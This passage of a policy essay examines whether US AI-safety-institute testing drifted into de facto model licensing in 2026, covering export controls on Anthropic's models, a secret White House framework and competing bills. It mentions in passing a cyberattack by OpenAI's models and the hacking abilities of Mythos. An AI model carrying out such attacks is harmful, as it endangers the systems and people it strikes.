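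The official's reply is also an unconvincing description of how free OpenAI was. Altman wrote that day that it was "bad news" and that OpenAI had been planning an open launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the center-left think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to everyone else. OpenAI had seen the government shut down a competitor's product two weeks earlier, so it had little need for a warning.

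Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, called the arrangement "soft compliance". She said that if the White House decides a model threatens national security, its developer cannot really refuse (Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). The best evidence against her view would be a developer that refused an American request without consequences. There seems to be no public example since June, but there is one in Britain, because Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI first.

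Ball's critique therefore holds up well for June 2026, although his account of the cause is less convincing. According to Roytburg and Nolan, Ball dated the informal regime from the arrival of Mythos, two months before the order. If so, the order added a procedure and a deadline to an existing practice. One shutdown and one delayed launch are also limited evidence of a permanent regime, and it is hard to assess how the administration has acted since then because it kept the rules secret.

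### A secret framework and a "morally binding" promise

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration finished the framework for voluntary testing by the August 1 deadline but would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News reported that the administration had still not published the framework on September 10.

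On August 4, more than a dozen companies sent representatives to the White House to discuss it. Gao reports that officials shared the details only with those companies. According to accounts of the meeting, the participants were still discussing whether they needed another session, so even they may not have known whether the text was final. Five Democratic senators had asked the White House for its criteria and for the basis of the restrictions on Anthropic.

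The hacking tests need to stay secret so that no one can cheat, but the government could still publish how long a review lasts, who makes the decision and how a company can contest it. As an example of what secrecy makes possible, the Center for American Progress says an administration could quietly accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and reject its Democratic counterpart. There is no evidence that this happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if it did.

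In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after a meeting with Trump. The commitment included independent audits and stronger internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball took this to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

By early December, however, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump had announced in October, had set December 31 as the deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). This is the clearest recent example of a voluntary measure becoming an expected one, and the change from promise to government deadline took about two months. But hiring an auditor is not the same as getting permission to release a model, and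 the deadline did not cover the institute's own tests.

### The bills of late 2026

At the same time, Congress moved openly toward regulation. On July 23 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, based on the oversight provisions of their draft Great American AI Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an approving commentary, observed that the discussion draft had become a bill in only seven weeks. The same week, House members proposed an AI "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). By September, Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Their draft would also have overridden state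 AI laws.

Three proposals were under discussion in early December. Hashim and colleagues say each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
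| Who tests the models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Approval required before any release | Yes, with power to block a release |

The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on December 3, is a full licensing law because developers could not release an advanced model without approval. Hashim and colleagues write that it would "in effect" formalize the Trump administration's current approach. The White House denies that it approves models, so it would presumably reject that description.

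The SAFE AI Act is more relevant to the institute because it would give the center itself power over developers. The center could limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. A body founded without regulatory powers would then have some of the broadest in the industry. Critics who predicted this outcome can fairly cite the draft, although it has only one Republican backer and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

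### Did the institute's testing lead here?

Anyone who blames the institute for these developments has to show that its testing helped cause them, not just that it came first. The strongest evidence is that the 2024 agreements and section 3 both involve a developer giving the government confidential access to a model before release. By 2026, the largest companies had done this several times, so the White House was asking them to extend a familiar practice. The center also tested GPT-5.6 during the restriction, and officials might have found it harder to set conditions for a launch without technical staff to check them.

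The evidence for other causes is stronger. The administration stopped Fable with export controls, which are much older than US AISI, so Lutnick could have used them even if the institute had never existed. The Commerce Department can require a license to send sensitive technology abroad, and its rules can treat sharing that technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The department can also impose the license requirement on a single company by letter.

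The center's findings did not prompt the decision either. Transformer describes the controls as the outcome of a struggle among people with influence over the president, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. The NSA was also testing Mythos by May, so the government could have reviewed hacking abilities without the center.

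Legislators mostly cite what the models did. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had moved her to support the Great American AI Act, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The kill switch bill followed a cyberattack by OpenAI's models. That September, advocacy groups asked the Senate for binding standards in the Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) letter, which cited that summer's incidents and whistleblowers. If anything, alarm is now giving the center more power. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that there might be sudden interest in "beefing up" the center after "some scary thing happens".

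Britain's institute is several times larger than America's, has publicly reported more flaws and has more influence over ministers. If testing led naturally to licensing, Britain should be closer to licensing than America is. But a leading company launched there without a test and faced no known penalty. The comparison is imperfect, because Britain has much less power over American companies than Washington does, and its government may not have found a way to compel them. Still, it suggests that licensing depends more on a government's leverage over companies and how alarmed it is than on how many testers it employs.

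The institute's testing probably contributed a little, by making early access normal and giving Congress a body to empower. But closing it in 2025 seems unlikely to have prevented the events of June 2026.

### Do the largest developers want these rules?

Some critics concerned about innovation think large companies encourage licensing to protect themselves from competition. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He compared AI executives who asked for regulation to the bootleggers who supported Prohibition because it was good for business, while Baptists supported it from conviction. In October 2025 Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic on X of pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and of damaging startups.

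The economic argument is sound. In a hypothetical case where preparing for a government review costs $5 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of its revenue on the review, while a company with $10 million would spend half. The secret framework may also favor large companies, because a startup that wasn't at the August meeting can't plan for a procedure it has never seen.

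The companies' public positions only partly support the theory. According to Gao, Anthropic wants mandatory testing and would let the government block high-risk models. OpenAI wants a single federal standard to replace differing state laws. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, suggested getting several states to pass similar laws so that Congress could adopt them as the national rule. Google would prefer to have an industry-backed body, under federal supervision, check voluntary audits. Through an alliance that supports open-weight models, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have argued that early restrictions on models would leave a few companies with closed models holding a monopoly.

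The opposition includes some of the richest companies in the world. Musk and Zuckerberg, who reportedly opposed the draft order, were not outsiders OpenAI was trying to keep out of the market. The split seems to depend more on how a company makes money than on how large it is. A developer that controls access to its model can change or withdraw it after a test, but one that has published the weights can't. Nvidia sells chips to both kinds of developer.

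Anthropic is also an odd beneficiary, since it has asked for stronger rules more than any competitor but is the only one whose newest models have been taken off the market. OpenAI reportedly supported the draft order, but within weeks it said this kind of government access should not become the long-term default. Still, companies can misjudge their interests, and they may have expected a gentler regime than the one they got.

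Legislators can reduce the burden on small companies by exempting them. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, applied only to developers with very large research budgets, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. This would protect most startups, though a company approaching the threshold might stay below it or sell itself to a larger competitor. In September, Schiff was glad that the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation" and wanted to require independent monitors for all companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). Startups would have more reason to fear that requirement than the FRONTIER Act if it did apply to every company.

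Some groups with no AI models to protect also want binding rules. Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies signed the September letter to the Senate. They wanted the government to set the standards because they didn't trust AI companies to do it. Some of the other signatories belong to the AI safety movement, so a critic of effective altruism may discount them, but that doesn't mean they are acting on OpenAI's behalf.

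Supporting the institute is different from supporting licensing. The industry groups that asked Congress in late 2024 to make US AISI permanent may have wanted to head off stricter rules, get free help from people with access to classified information about weapons, or have a government body vouch for them to customers. These motives are self-interested, but none necessarily involves harming a competitor. The institute could not require anyone to take a test, so it would have been of little use to a company that wanted to keep out startups.

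This lobbying is fairly good evidence that voluntary testing was not a heavy burden on the companies that did it, since they would be unlikely to have campaigned to continue it if it had been. It is weak evidence that the tests made anyone safer, and almost no evidence of how mandatory testing would affect smaller companies.

### Would a clear law stop the drift or complete it?

The MONITOR Act would complete the move to licensing by giving officials the legal power to reject any advanced model, under this president and later ones. To critics who object to any requirement to get permission, clear rules would only make the loss of freedom permanent.

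Many critics in 2026 objected more to arbitrary power, and some want legislation. The Center for American Progress would let the president temporarily restrict a model, but would require disclosure and allow courts to review the restriction and Congress to override it. Mowshowitz supports a formal system for the biggest models if it is hard to abuse. Even *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026), from a writer at the libertarian Cato Institute, said a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry if it replaced the states' conflicting rules.

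Published rules would have helped Anthropic in June. With a legal standard for how serious a jailbreak must be, the company could have argued that Amazon's discovery fell short of it, and a court could have ruled on the dispute. But a law could easily cause more total delay than improvisation does. A company that releases five models a year would lose 18 days if officials improvised and held one back for that long. If a law required a 30-day review of each model, and the company couldn't do other preparation in the meantime, it would lose 150 days. It would lose none if all the reviews overlapped with its own testing. Critics concerned about delay therefore have reason to examine when a review starts and what happens if officials miss the deadline.

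Ball has proposed an alternative to approving models one by one. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) suggests that private bodies, authorized and overseen by the government, could certify developers that chose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. In his 2026 version, as SmarterX summarizes it, government-certified auditors check each company against its own published safety framework. This would remove the government's say over individual launches. But the 2025 scheme could also become compulsory in practice, because investors and customers might come to insist on a certificate that brings legal protection.

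The House Science Committee's bill would make the center permanent and forbid it to regulate. The ban would be a firmer safeguard than clause (c) because a later president could not repeal it alone, and it addresses the fear that the center will become a licensing office. It would not have protected Fable 5, because the license requirement came from another part of the Commerce Department. To prevent a repeat, Congress would have to limit the use of export controls on models already on sale to the American public, or at least require the department to publish its reasons and let a court review them quickly.
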